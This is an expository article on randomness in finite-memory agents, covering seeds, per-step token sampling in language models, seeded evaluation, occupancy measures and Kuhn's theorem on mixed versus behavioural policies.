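# Randomness in Finite-Memory Agents: One Seed, Per-Step Sampling and Seeded Evaluation

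## Seeds, sampling and memory: the basic terms

A randomised agent is a decision-maker whose actions depend partly on chance. Examples include a poker player who sometimes bluffs, a network protocol that picks its own address at random, and a language model that writes text piece by piece. Game theorists study such agents because an opponent can exploit predictable play, and computer scientists also build them. The chance can enter once, before the agent acts, or again each time it acts. An observer often could not tell which had happened, but sometimes the difference is large. This depends mostly on how much the agent can remember.

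An agent must choose *a* or *b* ten times in a row. If it tosses a fair coin before every choice and plays *a* on heads and *b* on tails, each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences has probability 1/1,024. If it instead tosses the coin once at the start and plays *a* ten times on heads or *b* ten times on tails, only two sequences can occur, each with probability 1/2. Both methods give *a* on the fourth choice half the time, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell them apart. Seeing all ten choices would almost always be enough, because an agent that tosses only once never switches between *a* and *b*.

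An agent that uses chance only once can produce every sequence with exactly the same odds as the agent with ten coins. It can write each of the 1,024 sequences on a card, shuffle the cards, draw one and play the sequence on it. This requires a draw with more possible outcomes than a coin flip, and somewhere to keep the card.

### Policies and runs

A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, based on what the agent has seen. Game theorists call this a "strategy". A run is one complete episode of an agent acting, so the ten choices above make up one run.

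A pure policy uses no randomness, so the same observations always lead to the same action. This can be a serious weakness. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where every pure policy is certain to lose to the right counter-policy. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) describes the two standard ways of adding chance. A mixed policy picks one pure policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. A behavioural policy draws an action at random at each step, which is also called per-step sampling. The agent with ten coins has a behavioural policy. The agent with one coin has a mixed policy over two pure policies ("always *a*" and "always *b*"), and the agent with the cards has a mixed policy over 1,024 pure policies.

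A pure policy specifies an action for every history that could arise. In the ten-choice example, a list of actions is enough only because nothing happens between choices. An agent that picks a pure policy at the start has fixed how it will respond to events, but the events can still differ from run to run.

Ordinary software uses both kinds of policy. In IPv6 autoconfiguration, a protocol for assigning internet addresses, a device generates a random address at the start and uses no randomness after that. Cristau and colleagues describe this as a mixed policy. The secure shell protocol, ssh, draws a new session key every hour or every gigabyte. They class it as a "general" policy, which picks a behavioural policy at random and so can use chance both at the start and along the way. They also explain that a random draw at the start gives the agent hidden information, which it can use later to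 coordinate its actions. An agent can then play *aa* or *bb* with equal odds and never *ab*, even if it cannot see its own first move. Kuhn's theorem shows that mixed and behavioural policies are equally powerful when the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has observed or done.

### How a program draws a token

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the model's output is the whole set of probabilities, and that choosing one token from it is a separate operation. The randomness for that operation comes from a pseudorandom generator, a small program whose output looks like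 a series of independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A fixed rule then uses the probabilities and the generator's number to select a token.

The simplest rule for turning a random number into a token uses cumulative probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first covers the stretch of a line from 0 to 0.5, the second from 0.5 to 0.8, and the third from 0.8 to 1. If the generator gives 0.62, the program writes the second token. The generator's numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance of landing in a stretch equals its length, which is that token's probability.

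Most modern inference engines (the programs that run language models) use a different rule, the Gumbel-max trick, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. The program adds separate random noise to the score of every token and takes the largest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \left( \frac{z_v}{T} + G_v \right), \qquad G_v = -\log(-\log U_v)$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, $T$ is the temperature, and $U_v$ is a fresh number between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary. Aboulalaâ proves that each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. The method is fast because it needs no running totals or sorting, and a graphics processor can handle all the tokens in parallel.

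The temperature $T$ changes the probabilities before the draw. Dividing every score by $T$ is equivalent to raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and the random number 0.62 now selects the first token instead of the second. At 2, they become about 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263, which are closer to equal. Programs often also remove the least likely tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities.

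As the temperature falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the most probable token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, which engines offer as "temperature 0". Greedy decoding makes no random draw, so it is a pure policy and the seed has no effect. Its output is also a poor guide to what sampling produces. If the top token has probability 0.5 at each of ten steps, sampling produces the greedy text once in 1,024 runs on average.

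### Drawn seeds and fixed seeds

The generator's numbers are not random at all. L'Ecuyer (1996), in *Random Number Generation*, defines a generator by a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that leads from each state to the next, and a rule that reads a number off each state. The starting state is the seed, and the whole stream of draws follows from it. One classic generator multiplies its current state by 16,807, keeps the remainder after division by 2,147,483,647, and divides that remainder by 2,147,483,647 again to get a number between 0 and 1. From the seed 12345 it produces 0.0966, 0.8340, 0.9477 and so on, every time anyone starts it there. (L'Ecuyer wants generators this small retired from serious simulation, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.)

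With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every step, the cumulative rule uses those three numbers to choose the first token, then the third, then the third again. The Gumbel-max rule needs one number for each entry in the vocabulary, so it uses all three to choose a single token, the third. The same seed can therefore produce different texts under the two rules, so a seed determines a text only in combination with the program that uses it. Over many random seeds, however, the two rules choose any given token with the same probability.

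A fixed seed is one chosen in advance and reused, such as 42. With the seed fixed, the model and its random number generator together form a pure policy, in which each token follows from the prompt, the tokens already written and the stream of random numbers. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026), a work on compressing language models into faster text generators, formalizes this by treating Gumbel-max sampling as a deterministic mapping from noise to text, so the noise for all positions determines the whole text. A thousand runs from seed 42 on the same prompt therefore produce the same text, provided that the model's scores are the same each time. The runs can still diverge if the agent is dealing with a web page or a user that behaves differently on different days, since a pure policy responds to what the agent observes.

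A drawn seed is one that the program picks at random for each run. The run is still random, but all its randomness comes from that pick. L'Ecuyer calls a generator used this way an "extensor of randomness" because it stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The program has a mixed policy, because the seed selects one pure policy that the program follows for the whole run.

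Software differs on which of these is the default. According to the documentation for version 0.10.2 of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, the seed in its newer "V1" design defaults to 0, so results repeat from one launch to the next even at temperatures above 0. Modular, which makes a competing engine, instead documents a default seed drawn from a cryptographically secure source. A user who keeps the default may therefore see either one path repeated or many different paths.

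### Three seeds that are easy to confuse

The seed discussed so far is the decoding seed, which controls how a finished agent draws its actions or tokens. Experiments usually involve at least two others. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used separate seeds when training and testing small neural networks to pick up a red ball in a grid world they could only partly see. The training seed set a network's initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random actions during training, so a different training seed yields a different agent. Each map had its own environment seed, which determined the positions of the walls, the agent and the objects. Another seed, the counterpart of the decoding seed, controlled the agent's draws during testing.

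In the original tests, the sampling seed was tied to the map, so the outcome was a deterministic function of the network's weights. To measure how much chance this hid, Reveron-Fonseca replayed every saved network three more times with the same weights and new sampling seeds. Training runs are commonly summarized by a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent "acquired" the task, and 76% of the variation in this verdict between training seeds was noise from the evaluation. Differences between the verdicts of a few training seeds, each tested once, would therefore have mostly reflected chance in the tests.

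A grid world has a random seed that experimenters can set. A language-model agent that runs programs or calls outside services may work in an environment without one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that tool execution and event timing can add variation beyond token sampling, and fixing the decoding seed does not remove this added variation.

### Finite-memory machines

The agent with the cards needed somewhere to keep its card. To say precisely how much room an agent has, Main and Randour describe a finite-memory policy as a machine (a stochastic Mealy machine) with four parts:

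- a finite set of memory states;
- an initial distribution, which gives the odds of starting in each memory state;
- an output rule, which gives the odds of each action from the current memory state and the current state of the environment;
- an update rule, which gives the odds of each next memory state from the current memory state, the state of the environment and the actions just taken.

At the start of a run, the machine draws a memory state from the initial distribution. At each step, it draws an action by the output rule, the environment advances one step, and the machine draws its next memory state by the update rule. The machine carries forward only its memory state, so if two histories lead to the same memory state, it treats them alike from then on.

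Any of these draws can be deterministic, with all the probability on one option. A three-letter code marks the initial state, the outputs and the memory updates, in that order, as random (R) or deterministic (D). Four machines that choose between *a* and *b* show how the code works.

| Behaviour | Memory states | Where chance enters | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 1 | nowhere | DDD |
| One coin at the start, then the same letter throughout | 2 | initial state | RDD |
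| A coin at every choice | 1 | outputs | DRD |
| *a* first, then a coin at every later choice | 2 | updates | DDR |

The machine in the last row has one memory state for each letter. It always plays the letter of its current state, then jumps to one of the two states at random. Its first action is always *a* because it starts in the state for *a*.

RDD is the finite-memory form of a mixed policy. The initial draw selects one of finitely many pure machines, and nothing random happens afterwards. DRD is the finite-memory form of a behavioural policy. The agent with the cards is also an RDD machine. If its memory holds the unplayed part of the card, it needs a state for each possible remainder, or 1,024 + 512 + … + 2 = 2,046 states, while the agent with ten coins needs only one. With finite memory, the two forms are no longer equally powerful, and Main and Randour prove that RDD machines are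 strictly weaker.

A pseudorandom generator has the same structure. The UXL Foundation's *Random Number Generators (RNG) Overview*, part of a current software standard, lists a finite set of states, a probability distribution over the starting state, and deterministic functions for the transitions and outputs, which is RDD in the three-letter code. A language model that samples from a randomly drawn seed therefore fits two descriptions. If we count the generator's state as part of the agent's memory, the program is an RDD machine that draws once and is deterministic afterwards. If we leave the generator out and treat its numbers as new random draws, the same program is a DRD machine that makes a draw for each token. Engineers normally use the DRD description, which is accurate only to the extent that the generator's output can pass for independent random numbers.

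## What it means for two policies to behave alike

One kind of policy can replace another only if it behaves the same way, and researchers use at least three standards for this. The strictest, outcome-equivalence, requires two policies to give every possible course of events the same probability. A looser standard requires only that they take each action in each state equally often on average. The loosest requires only that they have the same expected reward. The agent that tosses a coin before each of ten choices and the agent that tosses once for the whole run meet the two looser standards but are not outcome-equivalent.

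### Outcome-equivalence

Main and Randour use outcome-equivalence to compare their finite-memory machines. The environment is a game on a graph in which the agent and an opponent choose actions simultaneously each round. Their actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. Two policies are outcome-equivalent if they produce the same probabilities over complete plays, whatever the opponent does and wherever the game starts. The definition doesn't depend on a payoff, so outcome-equivalent policies do equally well on any goal, including goals that depend on the whole play.

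Nobody could check every opponent one at a time. Main and Randour prove that a simpler test is enough (their Lemma 2.1): two policies are outcome-equivalent exactly when they give the same action probabilities after every history that the first policy can produce. A history is the record of states and actions so far. The proof depends on the fact that the probability of a history is a product:

$$P(h) = \prod_{k} \sigma(a_k \mid h_k)\cdot \rho(b_k \mid h_k)\cdot \delta(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k, b_k)$$

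Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\delta$ give the probabilities of the agent's action $a_k$, the opponent's action $b_k$ and the next state, respectively. Replacing $\sigma$ with another policy $\tau$ changes only the first factor.

If the two policies agree after every history that $\sigma$ can produce, the products agree for all those histories. Any other history contains a first action to which $\sigma$ gives probability zero. $\sigma$ could have produced the history up to that point, so $\tau$ also gives the action probability zero, and the history is impossible under both. Conversely, if each history has the same probability under both policies, their action probabilities must match after every history that $\sigma$ can produce. This is because when such a history is extended by one round, dividing the new probability by the old one, and then by the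 factors for the opponent and the environment, leaves the probability of the agent's action.

Two policies are outcome-equivalent if they differ only in instructions that are never used. For example, "always play *a*" and "play *a* until you have played *b*, then play *b* forever" are outcome-equivalent because an agent following the second rule never plays its first *b*.

The two coin-tossing agents fail the test at their second choice. After one *a*, the agent with a coin per step plays *a* again with probability 1/2, and the agent with a coin per run plays it with probability 1. (This comparison restates the single toss as odds for each step: 1/2 at the start, then certainty. Kuhn's theorem guarantees such a restatement for any agent with perfect recall. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, proved a version for the fully observed environments described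 next, and concluded that randomising at the start adds nothing new.)

### Equal frequencies

Much of the theory of sequential decisions concerns Markov decision processes. These are environments without an opponent, in which the agent sees the current state in full and the odds of the next state depend only on that state and the action taken. Here it is natural to compare policies by how often they take each action in each state. The usual measure is the discounted frequency, also called the occupancy measure:

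$$\nu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later steps count for less. A classical theorem shows that memory adds nothing by this measure. Any policy, however much of the past it uses, has the same frequencies as some memoryless randomised policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

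*A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) gives an early version of this result, in which the replacement policy may depend on the time as well as the current state. In state $j$ at time $t$, it chooses each action with the probability that the original policy would choose it, given only that the original is in state $j$ at time $t$. Averaging over histories in this way preserves the probability of every state-action pair at every time. Both policies start in the same state. If their state-action probabilities match at one time, they reach each state at the next time with equal probability, because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the latest state and action. The replacement then divides each state's probability among the actions just as the original does on average, so the state-action probabilities match again.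 *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) cites the result as Theorem 5.5.1 of Puterman's standard textbook.

Discounting makes the clock unnecessary. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof to Borkar in 1988, and the construction is short. The memoryless counterpart chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

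$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{b} \nu(s,b)}$$

which is the share of the discounted time in $s$ that the original policy spends on $a$.

The ten-choice example has only one state, and the agent with a coin per run plays *a* with probability 1/2 at each step. Its memoryless counterpart therefore also plays *a* with probability 1/2 at each step, so it is the agent with a coin per step. The construction preserves the probability of each choice but loses the guarantee that all ten choices agree.

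Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) prove a theorem in the opposite direction in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. They show that a mixture of pure memoryless policies, one of which the agent draws at the start, can match the discounted frequencies of a memoryless randomised policy. If the randomised policy uses *M* more actions, counted over all states, than a pure policy would, then *M* + 1 pure policies are enough. The coin-per-step agent uses one extra action, so two pure policies are enough to match it, "always *a*" and "always *b*", drawn with equal odds. The match covers only frequencies, since no mixture of those two policies can produce a run with both letters in it.

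The odds of the draw at the start can differ greatly from the odds at each step. Suppose an agent in a room can stay or leave for good at each step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. One policy tosses a fair coin at the start, then either stays forever or leaves at once. Staying forever has a discounted count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and leaving at once has a count of 1. Averaging over the coin toss gives 5 for staying and 0.5 for leaving. The memoryless counterpart therefore leaves with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, at every step.

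These two policies have identical discounted frequencies, but the first leaves the room in half of all runs and the second eventually leaves in all of them. Discounting hides the difference because it gives most of the late departures very little weight. The memoryless counterpart therefore gives the wrong probability that an irreversible action *ever* happens. Derman and Strauch's rule with a clock gives the right one in this case, because it leaves with probability 1/2 at the first step and never afterwards.

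The same room shows why Derman and Strauch wanted policies that could use the clock. They studied long-run averages, which have no discount. Averaged over runs, the coin-tossing policy spends half its time in the room. A memoryless policy with any chance of leaving eventually spends almost all its time outside, and one with no chance of leaving stays in the room forever, so no memoryless policy gives one half. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) identifies a related limit, which is that a memoryless counterpart may not exist where the expected total count is infinite.

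Even with discounting, a policy's memoryless counterpart depends on the discount factor and on where the agent starts. In a one-state environment, a policy that plays *a* once and then always plays *b* has a counterpart that plays *a* with probability 1 − $\gamma$, which is 0.1 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.5. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, stresses the dependence on the distribution of starting states. A memoryless policy that matches the original from one starting state may fail to match it from another.

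### Equal expected reward

Suppose that each action in each state earns a fixed reward $r(s,a)$ and that the total for a run is the discounted sum of these rewards. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected total is

$$V = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)$$

This formula depends on the policy only through its frequencies, so two policies with equal frequencies have equal expected reward for every additive reward function of this kind. Mansour (1999), in *The Return Function*, uses the version of the theorem that matches probabilities at every time to derive the same conclusion for finite runs and for long-run averages.

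If two policies have equal expected total reward under every additive reward function, they have the same state-action frequencies. This is because a reward function can give 1 for one state-action pair and 0 for everything else, which makes the expected total equal to the frequency of that pair. Equal reward under a single reward function is much weaker evidence that the policies behave alike. If *a* and *b* both earn 1, "always *a*" and "always *b*" earn the same total even though they never choose the same action.

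This is why researchers can often leave memory out when they search for good policies in fully observed environments. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) uses the theorem to study an algorithm whose recommendations a person follows only some of the time. If the person decides independently at each step whether to follow the advice, with the same average rate of following it, an algorithm that tracks the whole history can do no better than one that looks only at the current state. Leaving memory out is justified there because the objective is an expected sum. This justification does not extend to objectives that depend on how the rewards are spread across runs.

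### Ten coins against one

The ten-choice example shows how large that spread can be.

| | A coin per step | A coin per run |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of *a* at any given step | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected number of *a*'s in a run | 5 | 5 |
| Variance of that number | 2.5 | 25 |
| Exactly five *a*'s | 252/1,024 (24.6%) | 0 |
| Eight or more *a*'s | 56/1,024 (5.5%) | 50% |
| Ten *a*'s | 1/1,024 (0.1%) | 50% |
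| No *a* at all | 1/1,024 (0.1%) | 50% |

The figure of 56 counts the 45 sequences with eight *a*'s, the 10 with nine and the one with ten.

Suppose each *a* spends one dollar and a run may spend at most seven. The agent with a coin per step exceeds this limit in about one run in eighteen, and the agent with a coin per run exceeds it in about half. A limit on *expected* spending would not distinguish them, since both spend five dollars on average. Denardo and colleagues study problems with constraints on expected totals. They show that with *K* such constraints, if any policy satisfies them all, some optimal policy consists of picking one of at most *K* + 1 pure policies at random at the start. Such a policy can satisfy every constraint on average and still overspend heavily whenever it picks an expensive pure policy. Concentrating an action in some runs also affects how often a tester sees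 a run with any bad action in it.

The two agents have the same worst case if the question is only whether ten *a*'s are possible, since both can play them. In general, *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* proves that a memoryless counterpart gives positive probability to any trajectory the original policy generates. But one agent plays ten *a*'s in half of all runs and the other in about one in a thousand, and most people who ask about the worst case would want to know that.

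Both agents average five *a*'s per run over many runs. After 100 runs, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is 0.16 with a coin per step and 0.5 with a coin per run. The variance is ten times larger with a coin per run, so an experimenter needs ten times as many runs of that agent for the same precision.

We can infer more about whole runs from equal frequencies when the state records more of the past. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011), which studies both the mean and the variance of the total reward, defines policies that read an augmented state as well as policies that read only the original one. If the state in the ten-choice example also records how many *a*'s the agent has played, Derman and Strauch's construction yields a rule that tosses a coin at the first step and then repeats the letter it started with, because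 the count reveals that letter. This rule breaks the seven-dollar limit exactly as often as the original. If the state records the entire history, matching frequencies at every time amounts to outcome-equivalence from that starting point.

### Where a fixed seed falls short

An agent with a fixed seed follows one pure policy, which in general does not match the original randomised policy by any of the three standards. For example, suppose an agent uses L'Ecuyer's small generator with the seed 12345, and plays *a* when the number is below 0.5 and *b* otherwise. Its first ten actions are *abbaaabbbb* on every run.

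After the first *a*, the fixed-seed agent is certain to play *b* next, while the coin-per-step agent plays it half the time, so the two are not outcome-equivalent. Their action frequencies differ at every step because each of the fixed-seed agent's choices is certain. If *a* earns a dollar and *b* earns nothing, the fixed-seed agent earns four dollars per run, while the coin-per-step agent earns an expected five.

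Some seeds would earn the right total by luck, because about a quarter of all ten-letter sequences contain exactly five *a*'s. Such a seed would still get the probability of every step wrong, and its total would usually be wrong too if an *a* earned more late in the run than early.

A more principled exception is a policy that randomises only among actions with the highest long-term value. *The Fundamental Theorem* includes a proof that any such policy is optimal in a finite Markov decision process, so it loses no expected reward when a fixed seed settles the ties. If a policy sometimes takes worse actions, its reward under a fixed seed depends on which actions the seed selects.

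## Kuhn's theorem: when one draw at the start equals a draw at every step

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for an agent with perfect recall, every mixed policy has an outcome-equivalent behavioural policy, and vice versa. Robert Aumann extended the theorem to infinite games in 1964.

The theorem greatly reduces how many numbers are needed to specify an agent's random behaviour. An agent that may face 20 distinct decision situations, with two actions in each, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 pure policies. A mixed policy needs a weight for each of them, while a behavioural policy needs only 20 probabilities. Foo and Schipper (2026) observe in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that nearly all of game theory assumes perfect recall, and that much of it relies on some consequence of Kuhn's theorem.

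### Perfect recall

An agent with perfect recall never forgets what it has observed or done. To make this precise, game theorists draw the game as a tree, in which exactly one path leads to each position. They group positions that the agent cannot tell apart when it has to act into an information set, and the agent's policy must treat all positions in the same set alike.

The agent's record at a position lists the information sets it passed through on the way there and the action it took at each. Foo and Schipper show that the agent has perfect recall exactly when any two positions in the same information set have the same record. If the records differed, an agent that remembered its own record could use it to tell the positions apart.

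An agent has perfect information if it always knows exactly which position in the game tree it is in, so each information set contains a single position. In an ordinary game this implies perfect recall, because a position in the tree determines the whole path to it. Poker players lack perfect information because they cannot see each other's cards, but they have perfect recall if they remember their own cards, the bets they saw and the bets they made. Seeing the current state of the environment guarantees neither condition. A chess player who sees the board but has forgotten the moves may be unable to tell which of several paths led there.

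*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) defines perfect recall without a game tree. It treats a player as a team with a separate member for each decision. The player has perfect recall if each member knows everything the earlier members knew and did. For example, a player made up of Alice and Bob has perfect recall if Bob moves first and Alice sees his move, but not if they move simultaneously, because then neither knows what the other has done. A forgetful agent is like a team whose members cannot talk to each other.

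### From one draw to a draw at every step

Suppose an agent makes two choices and draws a plan for both at the start. The plan is *aa* with probability 1/2, *ab* with probability 1/4 and *bb* with probability 1/4. To find the equivalent behavioural policy, we check at each step which plans fit what has happened so far.

- At the first step, all three plans fit. Two of them begin with *a*, and their weights add up to 3/4, so the agent plays *a* with probability 3/4.
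- After an *a*, only *aa* and *ab* fit, with a total weight of 3/4. The weight of *aa* is 1/2, so the agent plays *a* again with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.
- After a *b*, only *bb* fits, so the agent plays *b* again with certainty.

Multiplying the step probabilities along each path gives back the original probabilities. The sequence *aa* has probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, *ab* has 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, *bb* has 1/4 × 1 = 1/4, and *ba* has probability 0.

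The general rule is the same quotient. Let $w(s)$ be the probability that the mixed policy draws the pure policy $s$. Let $S(h)$ be the set of pure policies that fit the history $h$, meaning that they choose every action the agent took in it, and let $S(h,a)$ be the set of those that also choose $a$ next. The behavioural policy then plays $a$ after $h$ with probability

$$\beta(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S(h,a)} w(s)}{\sum_{s \in S(h)} w(s)}$$

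If the denominator is zero, the mixed policy never produces $h$, so the agent may do anything there. Foo and Schipper give every action equal probability in that case.

The proof that the path probabilities match takes only a few steps. As in the test for outcome-equivalence, only the agent's own factor in the probability of a path needs checking. Under the behavioural policy, this factor is a product of quotients, one for each of the agent's decisions on the path. A pure policy that fits the history and chooses the next action on the path is exactly a pure policy that fits the longer history. The numerator of each quotient therefore equals the denominator of the next one, and they cancel. In the example, the product for *aa* is

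$$\frac{3/4}{1} \times \frac{1/2}{3/4} = \frac{1/2}{1}$$

This leaves the last numerator divided by the first denominator. The last numerator is the total weight of the pure policies that fit the whole path, and the first denominator is the total weight of all pure policies, which is 1. The result is the probability that the mixed policy draws a pure policy that fits the path, which is the agent's own factor under the mixed policy. The formula for $\beta$ does not involve the opponents, so one behavioural policy works against all of them.

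The quotient is a conditional probability. Once the agent has played *a*, an observer who knows the original odds should believe that the plan is *aa* with probability 2/3 and *ab* with probability 1/3, and the behavioural policy acts on exactly those odds. (A probability distribution over whole texts yields next-token probabilities by the same division.)

Perfect recall allows the agent to use the formula. An agent cannot tell the positions in an information set apart, so it must use the same odds at all of them. With perfect recall, these positions all have the same record, so the same pure policies fit each one and the quotient is the same. Without perfect recall, the formula can give different odds at two positions the agent cannot tell apart.

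### From a draw at every step to one draw

To convert a behavioural policy into a mixed one, the agent makes all its draws before the run begins. For each information set it might reach, it draws an action with the probabilities that the behavioural policy prescribes and writes the result in a list. The list is a pure policy, and its weight in the mixed policy is the product of the probabilities of its entries. Any one path uses only some of the entries. The unused entries can take any value, and the probabilities of their possible values add up to 1, so the probability that the list allows a given path is the product of the action probabilities at the steps on that path.

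The two-choice example needs three entries: a first action, an action to take after *a* and an action to take after *b*.

| First action | After *a* | After *b* | Weight | Sequence played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *b* | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | *aa* |
| *a* | *b* | *b* | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 | *ab* |
| *b* | *a* | *b* | 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 | *bb* |
| *b* | *b* | *b* | 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 | *bb* |

The two lists that produce *bb* differ only in an instruction that the agent never uses, and their weights add up to 1/4. Converting a mixed policy to a behavioural one and back therefore preserves the probability of every outcome, though it may split one list into several.

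Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, call a policy "product-mixed" if each decision point draws its plan independently of the others. Their 2022 paper defines behavioural policies as a restricted kind of mixed policy, which makes the conversion from behavioural to mixed immediate. Each decision point has its own random number between 0 and 1, and all the numbers exist from the start. An action may depend on all of the player's random numbers under a mixed policy, but only on the number for that decision under a behavioural policy.

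This half of the theorem requires only that no information set comes up twice in the same run, which is a weaker condition than perfect recall. Kuhn built this condition into his definition of a game. If an information set did come up twice, the list would give the same action both times, while separate draws could give different actions. This happens in the well-known puzzle of the absentminded driver, who cannot tell two motorway exits apart.

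### The cost of drawing everything in advance

The agent with the cards needed 1,024 plans to match ten coin tosses. Matching *T* fair tosses takes 2^*T* plans, one for each possible sequence, so a hundred tosses take about 1.27 × 10^30. A mixed policy over one million plans can match nineteen tosses but not twenty. The label identifying the chosen plan needs only *T* binary digits.

Making a separate draw for every history is often unnecessary. Suppose the agent sees a red or green light before each of ten choices. It could have to act after any of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 sequences of lights, but a run contains only ten of them. The agent can instead draw ten random numbers at the start, one for each step, and use each step's number to select an action with the odds the behavioural policy prescribes for the history so far. Different histories of the same length then share a random number,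 but no run contains two such histories, so the odds along each path stay the same.

When a run never ends, a mixed policy cannot match endless coin tossing by assigning weights to a list of plans, even an infinitely long one. Under coin tossing, any particular infinite sequence has probability zero, but a plan with positive weight would give its sequence positive probability. The agent needs a continuous distribution over plans. In principle, it could draw one random number between 0 and 1, because the number's binary digits behave like an endless series of fair tosses, but it would have to store infinitely many digits.

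Kuhn's theorem needs extra technical conditions when choices are continuous. Heymann and colleagues give the example of ultimatum bargaining, where one side offers a share between 0 and 1 and the other accepts or rejects it. Suppose the offer is random and the responder accepts exactly the offers in some set *A*. If *A* is so irregular that it has no well-defined length, the probability of acceptance may not exist. Versions of the theorem for continuous choices therefore exclude such policies. Heymann and colleagues describe Aumann's version as allowing an endless series of decisions in a fixed order. Their own version covers only finitely many decisions, but the order can depend on what happens.

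### Why the theorem needs both kinds of recall

The earlier agent draws *aa* or *bb* at the start, with equal odds, and does not know its first move when it makes the second. By the quotient formula, it must play *a* with certainty after an *a* and never after a *b*. But those two positions are in the same information set, so a behavioural policy must use the same odds in both.

No other formula for the behavioural policy would reproduce the mixed policy. A behavioural policy that sometimes produces *aa* and sometimes *bb* must give both actions positive probability at both steps. Because the draws are independent, it also sometimes produces *ab*, which the mixed policy never does. If both actions are equally likely at each step, *ab* comes up a quarter of the time.

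Remembering its own actions is not enough if the agent forgets what it observed. Suppose the agent sees a light that is red or green with equal odds, then plays *a* or *b*, and finally plays *c* or *d*. When it makes the last choice, it remembers whether it played *a* or *b*, but it has forgotten the light. A fair coin at the start selects one of two plans:

- On heads, the agent plays *a* on red and *b* on green, and then *c*.
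- On tails, it plays *b* on red and *a* on green, and then *d*.

Under this mixed policy, *c* always follows red and *a*, and *d* always follows green and *a*. A behavioural policy cannot reproduce this because the agent remembers only that it played *a*, so it must play *c* with the same probability in both cases.

These examples reflect Kuhn's original theorem that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed policy has an equivalent behavioural policy. According to Foo and Schipper, most textbooks and Kuhn's own later lecture notes prove only that perfect recall is sufficient. Heymann and colleagues prove that it is also necessary. They suppose that a player can reach the same state of information after having known or done different things. They then construct a mixed policy for that player, policies for the other players and odds for the chance events, such that no behavioural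 policy gives the same probabilities.

Their construction for a forgotten action is a larger version of the *aa*-or-*bb* example. The player tosses a coin and follows one of two complete scripts. A behavioural policy that matched this mixture would have to give every action in both scripts positive probability. It would then sometimes follow one script until the last decision and switch to the other, which the mixture never does. Their construction for a forgotten observation has the same form as the example with the light.

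The necessity result requires the player to have at least two actions at every decision, since forgetting is harmless when there is nothing to choose. The number of decisions must also be finite, and what the player knows at one decision must not depend on its later actions. Under these conditions, the result covers every failure of perfect recall in finite games. It leaves a small gap in infinite games, where the technical definition of perfect recall can fail in ways that the construction does not handle.

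Perfect recall is necessary only in the sense that, without it, some mixed policy has no behavioural equivalent. Many individual mixed policies still have one. For example, the agent with 1,024 cards can match its mixture by flipping a fair coin at every step, even if it forgets everything, because the choices in its mixture are independent of each other.

### Players who are unaware of some moves

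Perfect recall concerns what a player has learned and done. Foo and Schipper study players who may also be unaware of some possible moves, meaning that those moves have never occurred to them. Such a player cannot deliberately randomise over all its pure policies, because some of them involve actions it has not thought of. Foo and Schipper therefore treat a mixed policy as a prediction of how the player will act, not necessarily as something the player chooses.

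With perfect recall, each mixed policy still has an equivalent behavioural policy, and the proof uses the same quotient and the same cancellation. But the result also requires a condition that Foo and Schipper call nondelusion. Roughly, the positions a player considers possible must include a simplified copy of its actual position, whatever the player is unaware of. This condition is needed because perfect recall only prevents players from forgetting what they did, so they could otherwise "remember" things they never did.

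In one of their examples, player 1 can play left, middle or right, and player 2 is unaware that right exists. After middle, player 2 chooses between *a* and *b*, and if he plays *b* he then chooses between *c* and *d*. After right, he goes straight to the choice between *c* and *d*. Because he is unaware of right, he concludes that player 1 played middle and that he himself has already played *b*.

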